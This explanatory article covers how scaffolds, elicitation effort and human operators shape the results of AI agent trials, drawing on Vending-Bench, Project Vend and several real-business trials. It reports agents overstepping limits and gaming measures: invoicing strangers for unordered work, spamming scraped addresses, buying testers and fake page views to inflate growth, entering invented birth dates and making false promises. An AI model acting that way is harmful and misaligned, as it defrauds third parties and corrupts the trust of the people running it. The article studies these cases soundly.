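# Elicitation effort and operator skill in trials of AI agents

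## What a trial of an AI agent measures

An AI agent is software in which a trained AI model carries out a job over many steps, using tools such as email, a payment system or a file editor. Companies and research groups test agents by giving them real or realistic work, such as running a shop, negotiating a purchase or clearing an office inbox, and measuring the results. People usually report the results under the model's name alone, but they also depend on the instructions and tools around the model, the time a team spent improving them, the people who stepped in during the test and the circumstances of the test.

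### An agent that answers a shop's email

A small hypothetical shop sells lamps online and gets forty emails a day from customers who ask where a parcel is or want a refund for a lamp that arrived broken.

The **model** is the trained AI system before anyone adds anything to it. It can turn an email into a polite draft, but it has no access to the shop's orders. So somebody builds a **scaffold** around it: written instructions on the returns policy, a tool that looks up orders, a tool that pays refunds up to $100, notes on past customers, and a software loop that passes each email to the model, carries out the action the model selects, and feeds the result back until the case is closed. The model and scaffold together make the **agent**. Many engineers say "harness" instead of "scaffold". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the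 loop and "scaffold" for the instructions and tools. Both affect the result, so one word can cover them.

The **operator** is the person who instructs, supervises or corrects the agent while it works. In the lamp shop, this is the shop assistant who reads the replies each morning, tells the agent that a courier is on strike, and takes over conversations with the angriest customers. The operator may never have met the people who built the scaffold. An **intervention** is a human action that changes what the agent does or the result of its work, such as when the shop assistant rewrites a reply or pays a refund by hand.

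**Elicitation** is work after training that brings out what a model can do. Suppose the agent fails on most refund emails because the lookup tool rejects order numbers with dashes, and the instructions don't mention this. Someone spends an afternoon reading failed cases and adds one line to the instructions, and the refunds go through without any change to the model. The hours, the number of versions tried and the computing used make up the **elicitation effort**.

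A **trial** is an organised test of the agent on such work, with a measured outcome. For example, the agent might handle the shop's email for four weeks, and the outcome would be the share of cases it resolved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for a single attempt at a task, but when the test lasts a month, each attempt is better called a run. The guide also distinguishes what an agent writes from what happened. An agent can tell a customer that the refund is on its way, but the outcome is whether the shop's account shows the payment. Anthropic's sample scoring for a refund email checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than $100 and closed the ticket within ten turns, and a second model grades the tone.

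### The outcome function

The measured result belongs to the whole combination:

outcome = f(model, scaffold, effort, operator, surroundings)

"Surroundings" covers the task and everything the agent encounters while doing it, including customers, suppliers, the season and the law. Nobody can write f out as a formula, but the notation shows that changing any one entry can change the outcome, and that a report naming only the model leaves the other four unspecified. Chance also affects the outcome, so the same agent can handle the same email well on Monday and badly on Tuesday.

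Effort affects the result mostly through the scaffold, because most of the hours go into instructions and tools. It still deserves its own entry, because a second shop can copy the first shop's scaffold for free but has to redo much of the work if its returns policy and order system differ.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general-assistant work that requires web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a plain loop of thinking and acting, one split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one wrote a full plan before acting. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 percentage points apart when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software defect, and 14 points apart when those runs counted as failures. For GPT-5.5 the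 gap was 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data went against this prediction. The plain loop also had a somewhat different set of tools from the other two scaffolds, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than from how each scaffold organised the work.

The entries also interact. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's agent software than in a general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3% from OpenAI's, though the comparison covered just ten scenarios. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test on scientific workflows, four models ran under both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and neither scaffold was consistently better. Evaluators therefore can't measure the effect of a scaffold once and subtract it from every score.

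Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put numbers on the consequence. They analysed about 31,000 runs on 22 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and estimated how well each ranking would hold up under fresh conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a given model in a given scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves, which ought to survive a change of scaffold, scored between 0.15 and 0.84. More test tasks help only up to a ceiling:

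highest reachable reliability = V / (V + W/n)

V is the variation between models that persists whatever the scaffold, W is the variation that arises because particular models suit particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds in the test. The share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models is at most V/(V + W/n). If V and W are equal, this share cannot exceed 0.5 in a test with one scaffold, however many thousand tasks it contains, but can reach 0.8 with four scaffolds. This limit hardly matters to a company choosing a finished product, because it will use the model and scaffold together, but it matters a great deal to anyone who uses the score to judge the model alone.

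### When two things change together

Confounding means that two entries in the function change at the same time, so that nobody can say which of them moved the outcome. Suppose the lamp shop ran model A with a short instruction in spring and the agent resolved 60 of every 100 emails. In autumn the shop moved to model B, rewrote the instructions and added the refund tool, and the agent resolved 80. The owner credits the new model, which costs five times as much per email. To check, the shop has to run the two combinations it skipped:

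| Emails resolved per 100 | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 75 |
| Model B | 65 | 80 |

With these figures, the scaffold adds 15 emails and the model adds 5, so the shop could have kept the cheap model and still had most of the gain. If the two missing cells had been reversed, with 65 for model A in the new scaffold and 75 for model B in the old one, the model would account for most of the gain. The spring and autumn results are equally consistent with both explanations.

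Published trials often vary more than one factor at a time. In Project Vend, Anthropic's test of an agent running a small vending business, the second phase introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles together. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the better results therefore can't be attributed to any single change. Elicitation effort can also differ between models. Starace recounts that METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less effort on the rest. Varying one factor while holding the others fixed avoids this problem. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does so for model and scaffold, and adds that studies rarely establish how much of a gain comes from each.

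### Four kinds of trial

A *simulated business* gives the experimenter the most control. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers by email, negotiates with them, sets its own prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The instructions tell the agent that no help will come, so the score doesn't depend on an operator's skill during the run. Each score is the average of five runs. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Claude Opus 4.7 came third, $245 behind Opus 5, a difference well within the spread Andon Labs reports for each score. Epoch AI, a research group, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four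 times the best agent's result. The results don't show how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones, or whether the $47,000 gap reflects a limit of the model or a scaffold that hasn't been tuned for the task.

A trial in a *real business with real money* has real surroundings but little control over anything else. Andon Labs, a start-up, opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026, gave an agent named Luna up to $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, describes such businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). But people still did a good deal. Petersson acknowledged that staff signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Before Luna dismissed an employee for repeated lateness, Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for the attendance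 rules it had written and forgotten, then told it that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*. One clerk, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), said it was "almost like I'm running the store".

The model also changed during the trial. SFist names Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the opening and Mint names Claude Opus 4.8 at the dismissal, while News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was in charge during an incident in July. A scaffold that suited Sonnet 4.6 may not have suited Fable 5. Anthropic's engineers warn in *Scaling Managed Agents* that scaffolds encode assumptions about a model's weaknesses, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

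etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after about five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget remained, the shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI itself had cost about $20,000. These figures imply spending of no more than $60,000. News Anyway gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, so rent and the AI together cost $57,500. The remaining $2,500 can hardly have paid for stock, fittings and wages, so some of these costs must be missing from the published balance. A single shop with no comparison shop shows what can go wrong in such a business, but it gives only a rough idea of how good any of the three models is at running one.

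In a *company pilot with customers*, a firm lets the agent handle part of its real workload for some weeks. Because the customers, policies and staff are the ones the firm will have later, this is the closest test of what it would get by buying the agent. The weak point is usually the choice of cases. Suppose the lamp shop's agent resolves 90% of easy emails and 50% of hard ones, while the staff resolve 96% and 80%. If the staff give the agent 450 easy emails and 50 hard ones and keep 150 easy and 350 hard for themselves, the agent resolves 86% of its emails and the staff 85% of theirs, even though the agent is worse at both kinds. A pilot also tends to get more attention from the supplier's engineers than ordinary customers get. An average success rate can hide inconsistency that customers notice. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent with a 75% success rate gets three runs in a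 row right only 42% of the time.

A *randomised comparison* of people working with and without AI measures how much the people gain. Chance decides who gets the AI, or which tasks allow it, so on average skilled workers and easy tasks are spread evenly over both groups. Unlike the simulation, this design includes the operator, whose skill can affect the result. Suppose twenty of the shop's staff answer ten emails an hour without the agent and twenty others answer twelve with it. The gain of two could mean that everyone got slightly faster, or that ten practised users gained four and ten beginners gained nothing. In the second case, a firm full of beginners should expect no gain. The design does not show what the agent would do alone, and the result holds for the model, scaffold and training that those people had. People also know which group they are in, and may work differently because of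 it.

### Where the idea of elicitation came from

The term "elicitation" comes from tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early case for such tests, listed elicitation techniques among the materials that evaluators might do harm by sharing. Poor elicitation can produce a falsely reassuring score. If a model fails a hacking test because its command line kept crashing, the developer may release it, and an outsider with a working command line may then discover that it can hack. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied a purer form of the problem, in which a model can solve a task but does not show it when prompted, and examined when further training would bring out the ability.

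Evaluators therefore treat a low score as a lower bound, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends, and work to raise it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at what a model could do after the kind of improvement a motivated bad actor would make. How much work that takes is unsettled. Britain's AI Security Institute has a checklist for this work, and its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that such actors differ in technical ability, subject knowledge and computing power.

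Shops differ in the same ways, so commercial trials have the same problem. An owner might spend one afternoon on setup, watch the agent mishandle refunds and conclude that AI cannot do the job. This is under-elicitation, the mistake evaluators make when they underestimate what a model can do because they put too little work into it. The owner then goes without a tool that a competitor gets working a month later.

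Commercial trials can also err in the opposite direction, by using more effort than the buyer will. A safety evaluator who tries harder than any attacker would is at worst too cautious, but a buyer who relies on a supplier's best effort gets worse results than the trial showed. Some of that effort may go into working out the method in advance and writing it into the scaffold. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) notes that an open instruction tests whether an agent can discover a method, while a detailed scaffold tests whether it can carry one out. Suppose the supplier's engineers spent three months on the lamp shop's kind of email and reached 90%, while an assistant at the shop, using the same model after a day's training, reaches 65%. Both figures are accurate, but at forty emails a day, the owner planned for four that would need a person and gets fourteen.

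## Deciding what the trial is meant to show

At the lamp shop, the supplier's 90% measures what the agent can do when engineers work on it, while the assistant's 65% measures what it does in an ordinary shop. One trial can rarely measure both, because an ordinary shop doesn't have those engineers. Whoever runs the trial has to choose which to measure before anyone builds anything, since that determines how much work goes into the agent and who operates it.

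### Three claims

A **ceiling claim** concerns the best performance an agent can reach when a capable team tries hard. To support one, the supplier needs engineers who know the model well, enough time to improve the scaffold until more work stops helping, and practised operators. The supplier also needs **held-out tasks**, which the team sets aside while improving the agent and uses only for the final measurement. Without them, the engineers may test the agent on the same emails they tuned its instructions to fit.

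A **typical-use claim** is about the results ordinary users or firms will get with their normal effort. The lamp shop's owner needs this kind of claim before buying. Good evidence would come from a dozen ordinary shops, each setting up the agent with its own staff in the time it would normally spare. The supplier's engineers must not help, even by phone, because extra effort makes the trial a worse test of typical use.

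A **hands-off claim** is about what an agent does with a short instruction and no further help. The owner would want to know this before leaving the agent alone over Christmas. Somebody has to connect the order system and the bank account first, so a hands-off trial can take a lot of preparation. Once a run starts, people intervene only to stop it if it is causing harm, and they should agree beforehand on what counts as harm.

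| Claim | Effort before the trial | People during the trial | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | As much as still improves the score | Practised operators | Score of the best setup on held-out tasks |
| Typical-use | What an ordinary firm would spend | Ordinary staff | Average and spread across firms |
| Hands-off | Tools connected and tested, then no changes | Nobody, except to stop a run | Average and spread across runs |

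The ceiling can't be lower than the typical-use or hands-off result, because a capable team can copy a typical user's setup or leave the agent alone. The typical-use result can be higher or lower than the hands-off result, since a human assistant who distrusts the agent and rewrites its correct replies can do worse than no assistant at all.

It helps to write the claim as a sentence that could turn out false. The lamp shop might write, "Model A, in a scaffold that one assistant set up in two days, with that assistant checking replies for an hour each morning, resolves at least 70% of our email over four weeks." If the agent resolves 65%, the claim is false even if an expert would have got more from it, because the claim is about the agent as set up and checked by this assistant.

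### Why a failure proves less than a success

People who test agents often say that a success counts for more than a failure. The argument has four steps.

1. A trial tests a model in one setup: one scaffold, built with some amount of effort, with particular operators and surroundings.
2. "This model can run a shop" means that there is at least one setup in which the model runs a shop well.
3. If the shop does well in the trial, the team has found such a setup, and the statement is true.
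4. If the shop does badly, the team has ruled out one setup, and all the untested ones remain.

So a success shows that the thing is possible with that setup, and a failure shows only that this setup failed.

Changes to a setup that look minor can greatly affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test built from small interactive puzzles. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) recounts how two OpenAI researchers, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on its public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning available from step to step. The other condensed the history of a run when it grew too long, instead of cutting off part of it. An evaluator who had stopped at 13.3% would have underestimated what the same model could score by a factor of almost three.

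Step 3 depends on the success being real. If fifteen agents each start a business and each has a 5% chance of making a profit by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. A team that publishes only the profitable one hasn't shown that the agent's skill produced the profit. The agent may also have had unrecorded help, or raised the measured number without doing the work.

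Step 2 causes most of the disputes because it fits only the ceiling claim. That claim is about what the agent can do, so a success counts for more than a failure. A typical-use claim is about an average, so a shop that fails with the agent counts as much as one that succeeds. A hands-off claim is about a specific setup, so a failed run in that setup is direct evidence against it.

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs welcomes failures in the company's AI-run businesses as evidence. Where automation does not work, he says in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), "that provides information on how far away we are." That is reasonable if it means the distance for the model and scaffold together. Attributing the distance to the model alone assumes that a better scaffold would not have closed much of it.

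### "You did not try hard enough"

Some setups always remain untested, so a believer in the model can answer any failure with "you did not try hard enough", and no number of failed trials can prove the believer wrong. A supplier can give the same answer to every disappointed customer.

The claim that a working setup exists can be tested if it includes a limit on effort, such as "a team of two experienced engineers can find a working setup within 200 hours and $5,000 of computing". If two such engineers spend the 200 hours and fail, that is evidence against the claim. Someone may still believe that 2,000 hours would be enough, but that is a different claim about a more expensive effort, and a buyer can decide whether it matters.

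The record of the work provides a second check, because it shows whether results were still improving when the work stopped. Suppose the lamp shop's engineers measure the agent after every 20 hours of work and get 50, 62, 70, 74, 75 and 75 emails resolved per 100. The results have levelled off, so anyone who blames a lack of effort has to name a change the engineers did not try. If the results had been 50, 55, 61 and 68 when the money ran out, lack of effort would be a good explanation.

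A levelling-off can mislead, though, because the team may have run out of ideas. A team polishing its instructions could miss a change like the two ARC-AGI-3 settings for months. A second setup built by different people guards against this better. MINT Research describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents worked on research questions without human help. The agents finished the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A later run with a different system, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, reproduced nearly every failure, which makes one badly built scaffold a much less convincing explanation.

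Some people who build and test agents go further and argue that extra work on the scaffold is rarely worth the effort. In their experience with coding tasks, long efforts to tune a scaffold improved results less than switching to the next model did, with no extra tuning. If they are right, a modest setup already gets close to the best the model can do, and a failure is stronger evidence about the model's ability than step 4 allows. The argument is strongest for programming, where companies have trained their models heavily and refined their scaffolds for paying customers. Companies have done much less of both for running a business, so easy gains are more likely to remain there. Project Vend can't settle the question, because Anthropic upgraded the model and the tools together after the shop's early losses.

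A buyer can decide whether tuning is worthwhile by comparing its cost with the savings. Say 80 hours of tuning at $60 an hour would lift the lamp shop's agent from 65 to 75 emails per 100. At 40 emails a day, that saves the staff four emails, or about 24 minutes, which at $25 an hour is worth $300 a month. If a new model arrives in six months and does as well without the tuning, the shop will have paid $4,800 to save $1,800, so the owner should wait. Someone who wants to know what today's model can do at its best can't wait, because testing next year's model won't show that.

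### Two trials by Bottleneck Labs

Bottleneck Labs, a research group, ran two trials in 2026 that come close to a hands-off design. In the July trial, it put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of GutCheck, an iPhone diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. The agent, named Saul, had 24 hours, unlimited use of the model, a Mac mini with administrator rights, an email address, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* gives the prompt as one line: "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

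The agent received much more than one line. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026), a report for the Chinese edition of InfoQ, gives the full instruction. According to the instruction, this was the company's final review, the company would close and sell its assets unless revenue and users grew markedly, and money left in the bank would not count. The scaffold also sent the agent the message "continue" at intervals to keep it working.

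Saul earned nothing, and the app went from 61 users to 66. Websites blocked its browser as a bot, and Apple's and Meta's advertising systems returned login errors. Saul sent bulk email to people who had tried the app's test version. It changed the price six times in the last twelve hours and finally made the app free. It also ordered 50 testers from a testing service for $99.50 and designed the campaign to give them an incentive to pay for the app, which would have counted as growth.

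Several of these troubles came from the setup. Google Chrome used up the computer's memory and froze the run for three hours. The bank's card-issuing system was also broken, and Bottleneck Labs concedes that it had not tested for this adequately. According to 褚, Saul then spent another three hours persuading the testing service by email to take a bank transfer, and the 24 hours ran out just as the service was ready to send the app to the testers. These two faults took up a quarter of the run, and neither was related to whether GPT-5.6 Sol can find customers.

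Saul's headline loss was $447. Its cash fell from $350.00 to $250.50, and the $99.50 difference is exactly the price of the testers. The remaining $347.50 is most likely the cost of running the model, because Bottleneck Labs counted model usage as a loss in its September trial. This is an inference, and the price per token differs between the two trials. Saul's run used 320.7 million prompt tokens, the fragments of text by which suppliers charge, so $347.50 works out at about $1.08 per million, while the September bill works out at about $10 per million input tokens. Both figures could be right, because suppliers often charge less for text that a model has already processed, and the September trial used seven models at different prices. Anyone who quotes the $447 should at least add that only $99.50 of it left the agent's accounts.

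Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a September trial in which seven models each got $300, a Mac mini and 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs had replaced some weak tools, adding a browsing service that gets past websites' bot checks, and gave each agent a Stripe account for taking payments. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." This time the agents had to invent their businesses.

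None of the seven agents earned anything, apart from $5 that the Grok agent paid itself. Together they sent 2,797 emails and drew 11 genuine visitors. Their cash fell from $2,100.00 to $1,740.20, and etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026) puts the model usage at $2,833.35, or about $405 per agent. On average, each agent cost more to run than it had to invest.

Bottleneck Labs stopped two of the runs early after learning of complaints. The agent on Qwen 3.8 sold audits of software projects. When email services blocked its mass mailings, it sent 50 strangers invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered, because the payment company emails invoices itself. The agent on Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the forum Hacker News and emailed them repeatedly. It also sent unrequested invoices when it reached its email limit. Bottleneck Labs cancelled both agents' invoices.

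The two halted agents earned nothing, but they had less than 72 hours to earn money, so their results can't be averaged with the other five. Leaving them out would also be wrong, because that two of the seven agents had to be stopped is probably the most useful result in the trial for anyone thinking of leaving an agent alone.

Almost every agent spent most of the 72 hours in a sleep command it had issued itself, and the one on Muse 1.2 slept for more than 40 hours in one stretch. According to etailment, that agent had earlier ordered 6,000 fake page views from a free trial of a traffic service. The agent on GPT-5.6 Sol spent $58 on promotion and got a single $19 order, which the customer never paid for. A trial that lasts 72 hours may contain ten hours of work, so a report should give both figures. The sleeping may also have been easy to prevent. July's "continue" messages were one simple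 remedy, and a team making a ceiling claim would have to try such remedies before attributing the result to the model.

Commenters whom 褚 quotes raised three objections to the July trial: it was a single run with no comparison, no founder could reliably grow revenue in 24 hours, and the threat of closure strongly encouraged cheating. The September trial partly answers the last objection, since its published prompt contains no threat and agents still spammed strangers. But the worst conduct came from Qwen and Grok. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had bought testers in July, began in September by offering to repair web pages and sent 20 sales messages. With only one run of each trial, we can't tell whether the milder instruction made the difference or the new business and better tools did.

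### Fifteen businesses and a winner with no sales

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a larger trial of the same type, which Andon Labs published on December 5, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on Pion, Andon Labs' platform for companies run by AI. Each business got $1,000 and could hold and spend money, take card payments, publish a website, browse the web, send email and start helper agents. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours.

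The rules forbade cold outreach, which had ended two of the Bottleneck runs. Refunds had to be easy, delivery had to happen within 24 hours, and the product had to be something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The rules also forbade human help, but Astra requested it 21 times, and Neon completed tasks that the other two models passed to a human. Whether the trial was strictly hands-off depends on what people did with those requests. If someone completed a sign-up form for one business but left another waiting, that would have changed the result.

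All fifteen businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the trial's page, lists each business's result, so anyone can redo the ranking.

| Model | Loss of each business | Average loss | Standard deviation | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | $95 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | $171 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | $73 | 1 |

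The standard deviation measures how far the five results typically lie from their average. Fable's is large mainly because one business, a same-day printer of funeral programmes, lost $503. Without it, Fable's average loss would be about $128.

To judge whether two averages differ by more than luck, divide the gap between them by its standard error:

t = (difference of averages) / √(s₁²/5 + s₂²/5)

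Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations and 5 is the number of businesses per model. With so few businesses, t has to reach about 2.4 before a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. For Astra and Fable, the gap is $113 and the standard error is $88, so t is about 1.3. For Astra and Neon, the gap is $167 and the standard error is $54, so t is about 3.1. For Fable and Neon, the gap is $54 and t is about 0.6.

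The same comparison can be made without the formula. There are 252 ways to split the ten losses of Astra and Fable into two groups of five, and 64 of them give a gap at least as wide as the one Andon Labs found, so a random split would do so about one time in four. For Astra and Neon, only 4 of the 252 splits do. Astra probably did lose less than Neon under these conditions, though one wide gap is a little less surprising when there are three pairs to compare. The data do not establish that Astra lost less than Fable. If the true gap were $113 and the results stayed as scattered as they were, a trial would need about two dozen businesses per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

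Astra came first without selling anything because the score is average profit, and every model lost money on what it spent. Each model's spending is its loss plus its revenue. Fable spent about $1,711 and took in $697.91, or 41 cents per dollar. Neon spent $1,410 and took in $128, or 9 cents per dollar. At those rates, a model improves its score by spending less. Astra spent an average of $65 per business on advertising. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service for its businesses, and it read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away a Santa actor who was available in time. Andon Labs concluded that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy".

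A business that never opened would have lost $0 and finished ahead of all three models. Vending-Bench 2 avoids this flaw because its simulated vending machine has a daily fee that would empty an idle agent's account after 250 days. A team that measures profit over a few days should therefore report the result of doing nothing beside the agents' results. It could also charge every business a daily rent, or run the trial long enough for customers to come back. A ranking by revenue would have put Fable first, Neon second and Astra last. Neither the profit ranking nor the revenue ranking takes account of conduct. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not have, while Fable refused to give a false date.

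### What the losses support

The evidence for the hands-off claim is direct but thin. A model with a 45% chance of ending the 77 hours in profit would still fail five times out of five about once in twenty trials, so five failures can't rule out a 45% chance for any one model in that setup. If the three models are equally good, the fifteen failures lower that limit to 18%. That assumes the businesses' results were independent, but they all opened in the same week of the Christmas season. The September trial had one run per model, which is too few to rank the models. According to etailment, Bottleneck Labs concluded that the systems were unfit to run businesses alone. The earnings support so broad a conclusion only weakly, but the two halted runs support it much better.

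One case is enough to show that an agent can behave harmfully. If an agent invoices strangers in a trial, that proves an agent with an email address, a payment account and no approval step can do it. A company that plans to give an agent the same tools doesn't need a larger sample before it limits outgoing invoices. But seven runs are too few to estimate well how often agents would do this.

Neither series provides much evidence about typical use. No ordinary shop owner took part, and few owners would watch an agent sleep for 40 hours without sending it a message. An owner would also have had a reason to answer Astra's 21 requests. The trials were not designed to test whether those answers would have made Astra's businesses profitable or only made them lose money faster.

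The partial successes tell us more than the failures about the most a model can do. Fable 5.2 made eleven sales in 77 hours, which shows that, in that scaffold, it can think of a product, build a website, advertise it and persuade strangers to pay. GPT-5.6 Sol's results also differed between setups. It earned nothing for Bottleneck Labs in either trial but finished Andon Labs' simulated year with an average of $9,619. In the simulation, the agent starts with a kind of business that works and customers who want what it sells. Any account of what the model can do should include both results, and a claim that leaves out the setup will contradict one of them.

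Andon Labs concluded that the models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. A rough calculation for Fable supports this. All its sales came through Google Ads, where 1.7% of clicks led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for typical businesses run by people. Its eleven sales imply about 650 clicks. At 4%, those clicks would have brought 26 sales, worth about $1,650 at Fable's average price, against spending of $1,711. Its five businesses would still have lost about $60 in total, not counting the cost of filling fifteen more orders or the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs also left out. A team that wanted to make a ceiling claim would first work on improving the pages that the ads led to, since most visits ended without a purchase.

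## Setting up the agent: tools, procedures and instructions

A team that wants better results from an agent can make seven kinds of changes. The lamp shop's owner would probably try them in the order below, because adding a sentence to the instructions takes a few minutes, while adding a second agent raises the cost of every email.

| Change | At the lamp shop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer instructions | "A lamp broken in transit gets a refund without a return" | Facts and goals the model can't guess |
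| Required procedures | Look up the parcel before promising a date | A check where the agent tends to go wrong |
| Better tools and information | Show what the shop paid for each lamp | Data the agent would otherwise guess |
| Memory | Notes on customers who have written before | Experience from earlier work |
| Written guidance files ("skills") | A folder on courier claims, with a form and examples | A specialist's method, opened when needed |
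| Several agents | One writes to customers, one to couriers | Separate, narrower jobs |
| More computing per task | Longer reasoning, or several attempts | More chances to find the right answer |

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried nearly all of these on real customers in Project Vend.

### Project Vend, phase one

For about a month in spring 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a shop for staff in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model several generations behind today's. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* gives part of the agent's instructions. Under these, Claudius had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could pay Andon Labs' staff an hourly fee to restock the shop.

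Claudius could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change the checkout prices. It needed the notes because the full record of a month's trading would not fit in the model's context window. Its email tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without Claudius knowing.

The shop lost money. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It charged $3 for Coke Zero, which staff could get for free from a fridge next to the shop. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it asked customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Customers also persuaded it to give them discount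 codes. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense because 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to the codes, but it offered them again within days.

Anthropic attributed many of these mistakes to missing scaffolding. It expected stronger instructions, better search tools and a system of customer records to fix or reduce them, and better models to help too. It based this judgement mostly on reading the failures. Andon Labs had already given Claudius more advanced tools by the time Anthropic published its account. Anthropic says these made Claudius more reliable but gives no figures. The judgement is convincing for the cubes, because a shopkeeper who can see the cost price is less likely to sell below it. It is less convincing for the Irn-Bru, because the customer's message contained the offer and Claudius could already search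 the web for the price. An instruction to look up every request might have saved that sale, but a better model might have made it without one.

Anthropic could not explain why Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then told customers the next morning that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The setup had misled Claudius in some ways, such as by telling it that it was using email when it was using Slack. Nobody knows whether that contributed, but a team can rule out this cause by checking that everything in the agent's instructions is true.

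### Project Vend, phase two

In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, reported in December 2025, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the old model. The agent, Claudius, received customer-record software, a browser for checking prices and deliveries, and a stock list that always showed what it had paid. It could also send payment links to collect money before placing an order. It still couldn't pay suppliers, so a person had to check each purchase.

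Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before answering a customer who asked for it. Prices and quoted delivery times went up, but both became more realistic.

The team also gave Claudius a boss, an agent named Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused over a hundred requests to go easy on a customer and approved about eight times as many, so roughly eight requests in nine went through. If the average size of each concession stayed the same, the effect on the shop's money was:

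saving = 0.8D + 0.5G − 2R − C

Suppose that before Cash became the shop's chief executive, discounts, giveaways, refunds and store credits cost $300, $60, $120 and $40 a month. Under Cash, the shop would then save $270 on discounts and giveaways but pay out an extra $280 in refunds and store credits. Anthropic published the changes in the number of concessions but not the dollar amounts, so outsiders can't work out the real result. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash. Claudius and Cash also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" until the team tightened their instructions.

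Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, was more successful. Many of its products made a decent profit, and Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

The trial can't show whether the price check, Clothius or some other change produced the profit. The model changed twice, the team kept altering the setup throughout, and Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases. Tungsten cubes also became much easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave logos itself.

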